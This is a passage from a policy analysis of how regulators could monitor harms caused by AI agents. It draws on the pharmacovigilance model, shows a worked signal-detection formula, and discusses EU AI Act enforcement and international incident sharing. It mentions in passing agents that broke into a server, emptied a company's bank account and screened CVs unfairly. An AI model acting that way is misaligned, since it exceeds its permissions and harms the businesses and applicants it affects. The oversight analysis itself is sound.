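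Every company along the chain would have to supply data. In the banking case, that could include the model's developer, the bank, its payment provider and the customers. A cascade would also fall under several authorities, such as a financial regulator, a data protection authority and a cybersecurity agency. The proposal is weakest on who would take charge. Companies may keep voluntary commitments when nothing is wrong, but a company facing an expensive failure has good reason to consult its lawyers before sharing data. Most of the experts Mohanty interviewed also work for technology companies, which tend to prefer voluntary measures.

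### Sharing incident data and joint testing between countries

Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk, 20 other countries have signed up and the EU supports the initiative. Virkkunen has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations and mentioned talks in the G7. The United States opposes international regulation, which is a serious obstacle because the companies with the most relevant data are mostly American.

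Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue for many overlapping networks of governments, companies and researchers instead of a single central body. They think no one organisation can keep up with AI, and that if one network fails, others can continue. They compare this to the internet, which has no central governing body, but admit that engineers had to add much of its security afterwards. They also expect the deepest cooperation among countries with similar interests, which would leave out some of the places where agents' tools run.

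Countries can share incident data and test agents together with less agreement than a treaty requires. In 2025, safety institutes from several countries already ran a joint test of agents in a number of languages. Such a test could reveal that an agent treats Portuguese CVs worse than German ones. Countries could also share incident reports in a common format, and each would decide how to respond. But a report on how an agent broke into a server can help the next attacker, so governments may withhold the most useful details from countries they don't trust.

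### What monitoring of medicines has that monitoring of agents lacks

Medicine safety is a good model for this kind of cooperation because it also deals with harms too scattered for anyone to notice locally. In 1961 doctors in Hamburg and Sydney independently linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects. By then, companies had sold it in more than 40 countries. The World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme in 1968. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, now maintains the programme's database of tens of millions of reports and searches it for suspicious patterns, but national authorities decide whether to restrict a medicine.

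Its basic method compares the number of reports that link a medicine to a reaction with the number expected by chance:

expected = (reports on the medicine × reports of the reaction) ÷ all reports

The centre then calculates log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]. A value of 0 means no excess, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

Authorities could use the same calculation for agents. Suppose they had 20,000 complaints about recruitment software, of which 400 concerned the Irish firm's agent and 500 mentioned a missing qualification. By chance, 10 complaints would be expected to involve both. If 40 did, the calculation would give about 1.9, which means nearly four times the expected number. An authority would then know where to look, though the result would not prove a fault, since one newspaper article can produce a wave of complaints. The authority would not need to know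 how many applicants the agent had screened.

Reporting adverse reactions works for medicines because of several conditions that are missing for agents. A tablet keeps the same ingredients and its package carries a batch number, whereas an agent may have a new model, new tools and a longer memory by the time somebody reports a problem. Authorities also have no agreed list of the ways agents fail, comparable to the shared medical dictionary that doctors around the world use to describe reactions.

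A patient usually knows which medicine they took, and a doctor can recognise an unusual reaction, but the Brazilian applicant doesn't know that an agent was involved. Drug companies in the EU also only need to suspect that their product caused a serious reaction before they must report it, within 15 days. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this link to be difficult to establish when several companies' tools contributed.

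Finally, a medicine needs a licence before anyone may sell it, and its maker can lose that licence. The AI Act requires no such approval for AI systems, and most providers assess their systems themselves.

Even with these advantages, medicine monitoring misses most adverse reactions. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies estimated that a median of 94 percent go unreported. The system still finds dangerous medicines, because a pattern can show up in a small share of cases. Monitoring agents would not require perfect reporting either, but it would require stable product names with version numbers, a common list of failures and a rule that people must be told when an agent has made a decision about them. All of these are cheaper than continuous access to logs.

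### The argument that existing powers are enough

The Commission doesn't think it needs new safeguards. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security, according to Soares. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but says the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He also criticised the EU for learning about the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post", 高 reports. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, also complains about the pace of enforcement, but he wants new liability rules as well.

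There is a good case for this view. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months and has questioned more than 30 providers in that time. It can obtain access to models, order evaluations and require changes. A new law would take years, and the same understaffed office would have to enforce it. Nobody can show that the existing powers have failed until the office has used them fully. Over the next two years, money for salaries and computing would probably improve the supervision of advanced models more than any new duty would.

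The argument is much less convincing for agents that other companies build. More staff in Brussels would not help a national authority that has barely begun its work, and neither Brussels nor the national authority can analyse figures that no company collects. National authorities may examine any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even one outside the high-risk class. A company's financial loss is not among these risks, so even an authority with unlimited staff would have little reason to examine the office assistant that emptied the company's bank account.
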